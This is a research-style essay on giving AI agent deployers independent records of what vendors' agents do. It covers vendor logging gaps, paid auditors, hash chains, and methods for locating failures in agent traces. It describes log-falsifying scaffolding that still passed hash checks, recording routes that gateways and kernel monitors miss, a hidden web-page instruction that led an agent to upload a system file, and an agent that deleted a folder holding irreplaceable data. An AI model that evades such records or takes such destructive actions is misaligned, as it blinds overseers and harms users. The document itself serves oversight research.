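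Other customers had the same trouble checking whether the hackers had reached them. Wes Miller of the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023) said Microsoft was telling customers to examine logs going back to April 2021. By then, customers on the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023, and most of those on the E5 licence only to September 2022.

In this case, a customer that paid extra for logs caught the seller's own mistake, and 21 other organisations benefited. Charging for logs isn't sinister in itself, but when much of the benefit goes to others, each customer has too little reason to buy them. A customer that doesn't buy them also can't get the missing records later. If the retailer's vendor offered full traces only on a more expensive plan, the retailer could upgrade in June when it noticed the wrong refunds, but it could not buy the records from March.

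The Board objected to charging extra for detailed logs, writing, "This course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, give customers those logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. This is close to a right to telemetry, although it is only a recommendation. In the refund agent's case, such logs would probably record the agent's access to the old returns policy, because that document is the retailer's data on the vendor's platform. They would not record the agent's reasoning, and the entry might name the file but not the version.

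Microsoft changed its terms in July 2023, before the Board began its review. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that standard customers would get the detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft also doubled their default storage period from 90 days to 180. The rollout began in September.

CISA's director said in the same announcement that the agency had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year. Ordinary customers got the log only after that work and then a break-in at two government departments. Supporters of leaving access to contracts could cite this as a vendor improving its terms without a law, but a small retailer has nothing like a government agency's influence over its vendor.

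Microsoft itself lacked the logs to establish how or when the hackers had stolen the key. Neither free access nor a right of access would have answered that question, because the records did not exist.

### Leaving out or delaying bad news

Microsoft's public account of the theft was wrong for six months. On 6 September 2023 it published a post saying that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft found it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. It acknowledged to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it several times.

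Microsoft said the errors were "not material". The Cyber Safety Review Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would also think it could fix the problem. From the correction, they learned that nobody knew how the hackers had got the key, which is a good reason to reconsider what to store in Microsoft's cloud. The Board also said that Microsoft had cooperated fully with its review, so its failure was in not updating the public.

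A case from 2025 is closer to agent telemetry because the log itself was faulty. That July, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes gave a user the contents of a file when the customer's audit log did not show that Copilot had opened it. He found the gap by accident while testing a product that relies on those logs. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he argues that the gap could appear by chance, so many customers' logs were probably incomplete.

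Companies use these logs to show who has seen medical or personal data, or what an employee opened before leaving for a competitor. A missing entry is harder to notice than a false one because it looks the same as no access having happened, while a false entry will at least prompt someone to ask questions.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test a few days later in which the log correctly listed the files Copilot had used. But Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the fault at a security conference a year earlier, in August 2024, according to heise's German news report *AI assistant*.

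According to Korman, Microsoft said on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. Korman is also the only source for Microsoft's reasons, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* says that Microsoft "reportedly" chose not to notify them. Microsoft first told Korman that it issues a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that Microsoft had changed that policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. Microsoft answered that it had rated this flaw "important", which is below "critical".

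Korman accepts that this answer was consistent with the policy, but thinks the policy is wrong. That criticism seems right for a fault in a log, because an automatic update corrects future entries but does not restore missing ones. A company that had searched the log in June, found nothing and cleared a departing employee would want to look again, perhaps in other records of Copilot's conversations. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its 2024 post, encourage publication when a flaw calls for "action or risk assessment" by anyone else.

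Microsoft discloses many problems with its products. PUPUWEB's *Audit log property generated from default data loss prevention policy* (2025) reproduces a Microsoft notice from that December, which told customers that an audit log showed one of the company's email addresses instead of "Microsoft Corporation". OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a critical Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched and that has a CVE number. But Microsoft also assigns the severity rating that determines whether it has to disclose a problem. Customers therefore got a notice about the wrong name, but reportedly none about missing records of file access.

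A right to telemetry would not be enough on its own. Copilot's customers already had access to the audit log, and a copy of their own would have had the same gaps. A law would also need to require vendors to tell deployers when they find that past records were wrong or incomplete. This requirement would be easy to meet, and it would help even customers who never open a trace, because they might have relied on a report based on one.

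### Choosing the tests

A vendor can also shape what customers know by choosing what to measure, even without altering any logs. Microsoft published a white paper comparing how Copilot and several competing assistants retrieve files from SharePoint, its document store. In it, Microsoft warns that the competitors' connections can increase the risk that data leaves the customer's Microsoft environment or falls outside its policies.

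That may well be true, and is useful for a customer to know. But a rival's assistant has to move data out of Microsoft's environment to work on it, so Copilot starts with an advantage on that measure. A rival choosing the tests might have asked how well each product performs on documents stored outside Microsoft's cloud. This is a mild example, since most buyers would read a Microsoft white paper about its competitors with some suspicion.

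The same thing could happen less visibly with an agent. Suppose the refund vendor tests its agent on 1,000 requests, using a freshly built index of policy documents, and it gets 990 right. The vendor can honestly advertise 99% accuracy without having tested what the agent does when an old policy is still in the index. Even outside assessors can be limited in this way. OpenAI's, for example, work within a scope that they agree on with the company.

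With traces, a deployer could run the test that the vendor left out. The retailer could pull every refund since 1 March and check which policy the agent had retrieved, even if the vendor had never thought of the problem.

### Buying the company that makes the tests

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses such as leaking data, misusing tools or obeying instructions hidden in a document. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run agents, and to add reporting and traceability features to help customers document their testing. The deal was subject to customary closing conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

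Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 staff, that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, and that its users included teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Many of those teams presumably used it to test OpenAI's models against competitors'. The founders promised that the software would stay open source and keep supporting a range of models and providers.

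TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, a critical commentary, argues that developers valued Promptfoo because it was not owned by any of the companies whose products it tested. OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its own platform. Promptfoo already depended on OpenAI to some extent before the deal. According to the commentary, its default grader, the model that judges whether an answer passes, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

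The risk here seems smaller than it would be if a vendor bought its own auditor, because Promptfoo makes a tool that customers run themselves and doesn't issue verdicts on OpenAI's products. The code is open, so anyone can see if a test disappears, and another group can copy the project and continue it. Outsiders can't as easily notice a test that nobody writes. If OpenAI's engineers build a feature that helps sell their platform instead of a new attack that would embarrass it, the published code will show only the feature.

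There is no evidence that OpenAI has weakened the software. But a deployer that relies on independent tools could lose more of them. Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* describes the deal as part of an accelerating pattern of AI platforms buying governance and security companies. A right to telemetry in a documented format would make such losses less serious, because a new testing company could work from the same records as the one the vendor had bought. It would not stop the acquisitions, which are a matter for competition authorities.

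### An experiment with paid auditors in Gujarat

The cases so far show what one or two companies did, and people can argue about their motives. An experiment on industrial pollution in India measured how much it matters who pays for oversight. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where certain highly polluting factories must submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

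As safeguards, auditors needed certificates, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years.

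| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on accuracy | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

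Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the ordinary rules, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. They found that 29% of ordinary audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

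Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that did not pay them. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by honest auditors choosing the new scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

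Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or higher fees. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, for instance, auditors might have taken the higher pay and still written whatever the factory wanted. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

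The factory experiment is only indirect evidence about AI agents. It compared two ways of paying outside auditors, whereas a vendor that writes its own agent's log has no outside auditor. A company reporting on itself would probably be at least as tempted to misreport as an auditor it had hired, but the experiment did not test that. A large software company also has a reputation to protect, while a small auditor in Gujarat could profit from being known as lenient.

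A college could also return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same gases, but nobody can repeat the refund agent's run of 14 June exactly, because its documents, instructions and model may all have changed. A checker would have to compare the vendor's trace with a record made elsewhere at the time, such as the payment company's entry for the refund. It is therefore important that at least some records are outside the vendor's control.

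The experiment is most relevant to assessors whom vendors pay. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, certified and legally required to be accurate, but many still wrote false reports for the people who chose them. A law that let vendors satisfy a telemetry duty by hiring a certified reviewer could recreate that arrangement. It would be safer to assign reviewers at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of runs, although in Gujarat the fee was nearly twice the usual price.

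### Vendors' expertise, monitors' profits and deployers' secrets

Vendors can reply that they understand their own systems far better than any customer, and the Storm-0558 attack is good evidence for this. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Microsoft had been critically important in identifying the targets and working out how the attack worked. CISA could not reproduce the attack because it did not have the stolen key needed to forge an authentication token. Vendors also find faults that nobody else has noticed. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three serious flaws that Microsoft found in its own testing and then made public.

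But Microsoft's expertise did not prevent mistakes. It at first suspected, wrongly, that the hackers were stealing passes from victims' devices. On that advice, British investigators spent their first two days collecting as many devices as they could, especially iPhones and iPads. Wiz, a cloud security company, later concluded that the stolen key worked on many more types of application than Microsoft had reported. A vendor's knowledge is a strong reason to involve it in every investigation, but others also need access to the records so that they can catch its errors.

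A second defence is that a vendor caught hiding faults will lose customers. Bad publicity seems to have influenced Microsoft, which widened access to its logs soon after the intrusion became public and promised the following year to publish more flaws. But this defence depends on someone catching the vendor, and the State Department caught the intrusion with a log that most customers didn't have. A break-in at the State Department also gets international news coverage. If a small vendor's search index keeps returning old documents, probably no journalist will write about it, and each retailer may think the fault is its own.

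Critics of a mandate can point out that many people who complain about vendors' secrecy sell security or monitoring products. Pistachio sells a product that watches for suspicious behaviour by employees, and Wiz sells cloud security. TechTarget quotes one of Microsoft's harshest critics, Amit Yoran, who called some of its practices "borderline deceitful" when he was head of the security company Tenable. A legal right to telemetry would create business for all of these companies, and monitoring companies have reason to exaggerate the danger and the number of alerts that deserve attention.

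The monitoring companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims, and some of the claims hold up. Bargury had described the Copilot fault a year before Korman did, and Microsoft acknowledged it by fixing it. The older complaint about secrecy also had some merit. In The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, Microsoft defended issuing CVEs only when customers had to act. In 2024 it abandoned that position for critical flaws. The companies' interest is a better argument against forcing deployers to buy monitoring than against giving them records. If the law let a retailer read its own traces or use free tools, a monitoring company would still have to persuade the retailer that its service was worth the price.

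Deployers may not want a full record either. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that detailed Copilot logs could create trouble in lawsuits. If a log shows that Copilot consulted certain files, the other side may demand them. A retailer whose agent wrongly refused hundreds of refunds might also prefer an incomplete record, and could quietly switch off an export or let its records expire.

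A right to telemetry would therefore do little to expose misconduct by deployers unless deployers also had a duty to keep the records. Who should appoint a monitor also depends on whose conduct it is judging. The retailer can sensibly hire its own monitor to check whether the vendor's search index is out of date, because the retailer wants the true answer. But if a consumer regulator asked whether the retailer had been refusing valid refunds, the regulator would do better to appoint the monitor itself, because a monitor chosen and paid by the retailer would be in the same position as Gujarat's auditors.

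## How a record can be made that the vendor does not control

Even a monitor with no ties to the vendor can judge only the records it receives. If the vendor's software wrote all of them, the monitor can check only whether they agree with one another. Whether the retailer can make a second record depends on where each step of the refund run happens, because a recorder captures only what passes through the point where it is installed.

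### Four places to record the refund run

The vendor's platform can record every step. The retailer could also run a gateway, a checkpoint that the agent's tool calls must pass through. The retailer could monitor the operating system and network traffic of the machines it controls. The tools can also log the requests they receive.

| Step | Vendor's platform | Retailer's gateway | Retailer's machines and network | The tool's own log |
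|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Yes | Only if the retailer's website relays the chat | No content | No |
| Order lookup | Yes | Yes, with input and result | A connection to the database | The database logs that somebody read the order |
| Policy search | Yes | No | No | Only in the vendor's own search index |
| Model call and reasoning | Yes | No | No | The model's host may keep a copy |
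| Refund | Yes | Yes, with amount and result | A connection from the gateway | The payment company logs the amount and time |
| Final answer | Yes | Only if the retailer's website relays the chat | No content | No |

The table assumes that refund requests go through the retailer's gateway. In the original set-up, they went straight from the platform to the payment company. The retailer could force the change by asking the payment company to accept refund requests only from the gateway. The retailer's own list of the agent's refunds would then be complete, whatever the vendor chose to log.

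A gateway is less reliable for agents that can act in many ways. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can act, such as calling a remote tool, starting another program, opening its own network connection or leaving a job for a scheduler. Of these, a plain gateway is certain to cover only calls to remote tools. It also matters who runs the gateway. Microsoft's Foundry checks tool calls inside Microsoft's own service, so a customer relying on those checks would again have only a vendor's record.

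A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle cover 13 of the 15 routes. But it records file names and network addresses, not the content of messages, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. When Toyoda and colleagues tested a kernel-level product, it checked seven of 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls. Their tests replayed fixed actions along only four of the routes, so the figures for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs.

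*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can recover the content as well. It reads an agent's messages to the model on the agent's own machine, before they are encrypted, and links them to what the machine does next. In one test, a coding agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool recorded the whole sequence, from the page to the upload. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

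The retailer would like this link between what the agent read and what it did. But someone has to install the tool on the machine where the agent runs, and the refund agent runs on the vendor's machine. This method suits a coding agent on a developer's laptop, or an agent that a company hosts itself.

### Steps that happen inside the vendor's service

The gateway cannot record the policy search, which never leaves the vendor's computers, or the reasoning, which passes only between the platform and the model's host. An independent record of a hosted agent is therefore incomplete, and a law could make it complete only by changing where these steps run.

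The model's host has a second copy of some of this. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran coding agents in a sandbox that logged all traffic with the model, then retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls. Every copy matched their own log byte for byte. In the refund run, the host's copy of the deciding call would include the text of the old policy, so it would show what the model read, but not why the search returned that version.

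The retailer would struggle to get this copy, because the host's customer is the vendor. The copy may not exist if the vendor has asked the host to store nothing. It also isn't independent when one company runs both the platform and the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Managed Agents.

Moving the search would be more practical. The retailer could keep its policy documents on its own network and offer the agent a search tool there. The query and the result would then cross the gateway, and the retailer would have its own record of the agent receiving the 60-day policy, though not of the agent's reasoning. The vendor would have to support this, and the retailer would have to run a search service, but for a few pages of policy that should not be difficult.

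A more technical option is for the vendor to keep the recorder but prove which program it runs. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can give outsiders this proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) suggests putting the program that handles tool calls inside one, so that anyone could check that it matched a published version. That would make it harder for an action to bypass the recorder, though the paper leaves building it to future work. The draft standard *Agent Auditing Architecture* includes such proofs as an option.

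### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Where only the vendor can write the record, the retailer can at least make it hard to rewrite. The usual tool is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash, and in practice any change to the text gives a different hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

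Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy hash function is enough to show this by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 7, and the log holds three numbers from the refund run: the days since delivery (45), the returns window that the search found (60) and the refund in pounds (129). Suppose the vendor later changes the 60 to 30 to hide that its index served the old policy.

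| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since delivery: 45 | 31 × 7 + 45 = 262 | 262 | 31 × 7 + 45 = 262 | 262 |
| Returns window: 60, changed to 30 | 31 × 262 + 60 = 8,182 | 182 | 31 × 262 + 30 = 8,152 | 152 |
| Refund: 129 | 31 × 182 + 129 = 5,771 | 771 | 31 × 152 + 129 = 4,841 | 841 |

If the vendor leaves the stored hashes unchanged, anyone who recomputes them will get 152 where the log has 182. A more careful vendor would also replace the later hashes, making the altered log look consistent. But if the vendor had already lodged the latest hash, 771, with an outside party, the altered log's final hash, 841, would not match it, revealing the change.

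The toy function is easy to defeat, because the vendor could get back to 771 by also changing the refund to £59. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash. These systems also write every entry in one fixed format, so that a harmless difference in spacing doesn't look like tampering.

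The outside party can be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and record one value per batch on a blockchain. With batches of 100 and the fees they assumed, 100,000 events cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The hypothetical vendor with 200,000 ten-step runs a day would pay about $46 a day on the cheaper network, or less than 50 cents per customer. Using batches of 1,000 would cut the cost to a tenth, and each batch would still fill in under a minute at that volume.

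The retailer may not need a blockchain. The vendor could send it a digitally signed copy of the latest hash every hour, so that neither side could later dispute the value. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary, but a retailer and its vendor could name one in their existing contract. Whatever they choose, the vendor can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last submitted a hash.

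### Events that never entered the log

Suppose instead that the vendor's software never logs the policy search. The toy chain then has two entries, 45 and 129, with hashes of 262 and 251. The vendor lodges 251, and every later check succeeds, because the checks can detect tampering with logged entries but not the absence of an entry that was never logged.

Dai and colleagues tested this by making a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The scaffolding's hash chain passed verification in all 28.

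Records can also go missing by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Shaw tested a system that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and records each decision in a hash chain. Shaw crashed the system's database under a setting that reports entries as saved before they reach the disk. Over five runs, seven decisions the system had already sent out vanished from the record, but every chain still passed its checks. With the safer setting, Shaw ran 70 tests involving 13 kinds of failure and 155,946 requests, and no decision a client had received was missing.

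An outside copy of the latest hash would show whether any entry it covered had been lost. But in the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred recent entries did not yet have this protection.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that better cryptography can't reveal omissions from a log. On a given day, an agent might make only permitted refunds, or it might also make a forbidden one that the vendor's software leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which happened, however well the vendor signs and seals it.

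One forbidden refund in an outside record disproves the claim that the agent makes only permitted refunds. Confirming the claim is harder, because it requires an outside record that no refund could have bypassed. The retailer would have such a record if its payment company accepted requests only from the retailer's gateway, but it has nothing similar for policy searches.

### Comparing two logs

If the retailer's gateway counts 200 refund requests in a day and the vendor's trace lists 197, at least three are missing from the trace. Comparing totals is a quick check, but matching individual calls is safer, because one omitted refund and one invented refund would cancel out in the totals. The retailer should also look for unmatched entries in both records. An entry found only in the gateway's record suggests an omission from the trace, while one found only in the trace suggests a call that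 was invented or took another route.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. When Shaw's system was slow, the agent's side timed out and wrote its own records, which left 65 calls with two records each. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a constructed case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log lists three. A person using the same account may have sent the fourth, an ambiguity that a separate account for the agent would remove.

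If the two logs share no identifier for each call, the retailer can match refunds by order number, amount and time.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work when the second log is nearly complete. Their sandbox recorded everything the scaffolding exchanged with the model, every program it started and every file it changed. They altered agents' records by removing, changing or adding one item. Using rules they had fixed before the runs, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

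An earlier test shows how much the rules matter. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the final tool result of a run never goes back to the model, which is harmless. A monitor would probably need a trial period with each vendor's format before its alarms were reliable.

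People did much worse without a second log. Three volunteers read each altered record, and a majority noticed the change in only 37% of cases. The AI model with the fewest false alarms detected the change in 49%.

The comparison also turned up a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which left tool calls out of its own record in 19 of 28 runs. When a reply from the model contained several tool calls, the scaffolding rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The finished record looked complete, and there is no sign that the omission was deliberate.

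In another experiment, the scaffolding gave the model a false report that a failed software test had passed. The log of model traffic then contained the false result, but the log of the programs themselves showed the failure in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. Similarly, if the vendor's platform gave the refund agent's model a false report that a failed refund had succeeded, the model host's copy would show a success, and the retailer would need the payment company's log to discover the failure.

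The retailer can't expect results as good as these for the whole run, because only the order lookup and the refund pass through its gateway. If the vendor omits a policy search from its trace, the gateway's totals won't reveal it. The retailer could look for runs in which the trace shows a refund with no search before it. Such a run would be a good reason to question the vendor, but the agent may not have searched.

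### What sampling leaves out

All of this assumes that the vendor records every run. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can Actually Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) points out that modern tracing descends from Dapper, a Google system that kept one trace in 1,024.

Even a fault that recurs every day can be missing from such a small sample. Suppose the old policy caused one wrong refund a day, or about 105 by 14 June. If the vendor kept one trace in 1,024 at random, the chance that it kept a trace of at least one of those refunds would be only about 10%. If it kept 1%, the chance would be about 65%, and the retailer would probably have only one or two traces to examine.

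Sampling also ruins the comparison of logs. If the vendor keeps traces for only two of the day's 200 refunds, 198 refunds in the gateway's log will have no matching trace, and the retailer can't tell which traces the vendor omitted deliberately and which are missing because of sampling.

If the vendor keeps every record, a monitor can safely read just a sample. If 3% of refunds are missing from the vendor's log, checking 100 randomly chosen gateway entries gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is less likely to catch rare omissions. If one refund in 200 is missing, checking 20 entries gives only a 10% chance of finding it, so for payments it would be better for the retailer to have software match every gateway entry against the log.

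### Prototypes and systems in use

Most of these measurements come from prototypes. Agent Flight Recorder is about 1,500 lines of code, and its developers tested it mainly on artificial workloads, with 38 events from real coding runs as a check. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. With all its protections on, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. But it is not designed to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, and it leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

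Shaw tested the speed of a stricter design, in which the system sends no decision until the record of it is safely on disk. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. On one laptop, the system could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer before delays became too long. The retailer's 2,000 runs a day, with two gateway calls each, would need only about one decision every 22 seconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

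The retailer would have more reason to worry about the recorder failing. Under the strict setting, a failure would stop all refunds. By default, the system lets calls through and notes that they ran without a recorded decision. The retailer might accept that for order lookups but insist on the strict setting for payments.

Some of the parts are already in ordinary use. Companies can buy gateways for agents, and Toyoda and colleagues ran their tests on two, one from Microsoft. Amazon's CloudTrail protects logs of cloud activity with chained hashes, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that customers still have to trust Amazon as the operator.

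Agents' own records are much less advanced. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Dai and colleagues had one AI model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and a second model check its verdicts. They found that none kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

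*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, rates how mature each kind of mechanism is. Ordinary credentials and access controls are in everyday use. Records that trace the causes of an agent's actions have been prototyped and tested, but only within single organisations. The review lists the matching of audit records across organisations, which the refund run would require, as an open problem.

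## Whether fuller records help people find and explain failures

Even if a trace is complete and accurate, somebody still has to find the mistake in it. That is easy in the refund run, which has six steps and one outdated document. Other agents take a hundred steps or more, and the step that ruined the result may have looked harmless at the time. Researchers have tested how well AI models find such steps, and some have removed parts of the record to see how much each part helps.

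### Two datasets from 2025

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compiled Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts divided up the logs and marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They then checked one another's work.

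They asked AI models, mainly GPT-4o, to name the same agent and step. The models identified the agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once, getting 53.5% right. They identified the step most accurately when they read one step at a time, but got only 14.2% right. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step was close to zero with every method.

Deployers need to know both which agent caused a failure and at which step. If the refund agent passes a job to another vendor's delivery agent and the job fails, the retailer can work out which vendor to call once it knows which agent was responsible, but someone has to know which step went wrong to fix the fault.

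The experts found the work hard too. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test. Annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each of 148 traces, which the researchers had collected using OpenTelemetry, and marked 841 errors. A model had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on traces of research tasks and 5% on traces of software tasks, and three of the eight models could not process the longest traces. The researchers work for Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if general-purpose models do badly. But they published the data, and other groups have since used it.

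### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better, though they still miss the decisive step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in only 36%. On the shorter runs, which average nine steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step most often, in 52% of runs. The percentages suggest the test included only 28 of the longer runs, so a single run changes the score by nearly four points.

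Specialised methods can help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that first narrows down the steps that may have caused a failure. It reports that the method correctly identifies the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the responsible step 50.0% of the time.

The best result on TRAIL comes from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' software has a model judge each step separately and then looks at the run as a whole. About 62% of the errors the software reported on research tasks, and 64% on software tasks, matched the annotators' labels in both location and type. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 15% and 1%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which was testing its own product. The score counts only errors that the software reported, so the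 software could score well while missing many others.

Mistakes in long runs remain difficult to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of up to 200 steps, in which people had marked the first mistake. The best of six leading models found that mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on these human labels beat all six, so general-purpose models may do badly partly because nobody has trained them to find mistakes.

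*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a method that looked promising on Who&When did worse on TRAIL's long traces than guessing a fixed position. GPT-4o never identified the exact step in those traces and came within two steps in only 18% of them. But GPT-4o is an old model, and most of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so current scores are probably higher.

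Some of the apparent mistakes are also defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and finds that models do well when the answer key allows for several and each model can answer more than once. Mahale's two methods, for example, usually traced the failure to different steps of the same simulated run. Such disagreement is fine for debugging, but in a dispute over money, the vendor and the retailer would each choose the explanation that suited them.

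Deployers can also learn more from many runs than from one. Zhang and colleagues found that although their methods were poor on single failures, all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system. Suppose software names the right step in 36% of runs, and the old policy had caused 105 wrong refunds by 14 June. About 38 of the answers would name the policy search. If the other 67 were spread over the remaining steps, the search would be named most often. This wouldn't work if the software made the same mistake every time, which is quite possible when the runs are so similar.

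### Which parts of the record help

A reviewer who sees only the result can miss serious harm. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find and then finished its task. The run counted as solved, but the folder held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. Anyone who read the agent's commands could have seen the deletion.

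Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, made the most useful comparison of partial and full records. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and gave an AI reviewer different amounts of information about each. The thinnest version contained each step's output, including any tool logs. The fullest also contained everything the model was given as input at each step and a description of the system, including its code.

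| What the reviewer saw | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement. That is accurate as a relative figure, but even with the full record, the reviewer missed the decisive step 70% of the time. Letting the reviewer rerun parts of the job raised the score only to 33%.

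The inputs made more difference than the description of the system. This is encouraging for supporters of a right to telemetry because inputs, such as the old policy in the refund run, belong in a trace, whereas few vendors would hand over their code. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because the dataset records only outputs.

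In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults that closely resemble the stale policy. In each of 216 artificial runs, one component chose a wrong reference, such as an outdated version of a record. Later steps followed the reference correctly, and a final check showed that the agent had updated the wrong record. Five leading models then searched these runs, mixed with 96 clean ones, for the step where the fault began.

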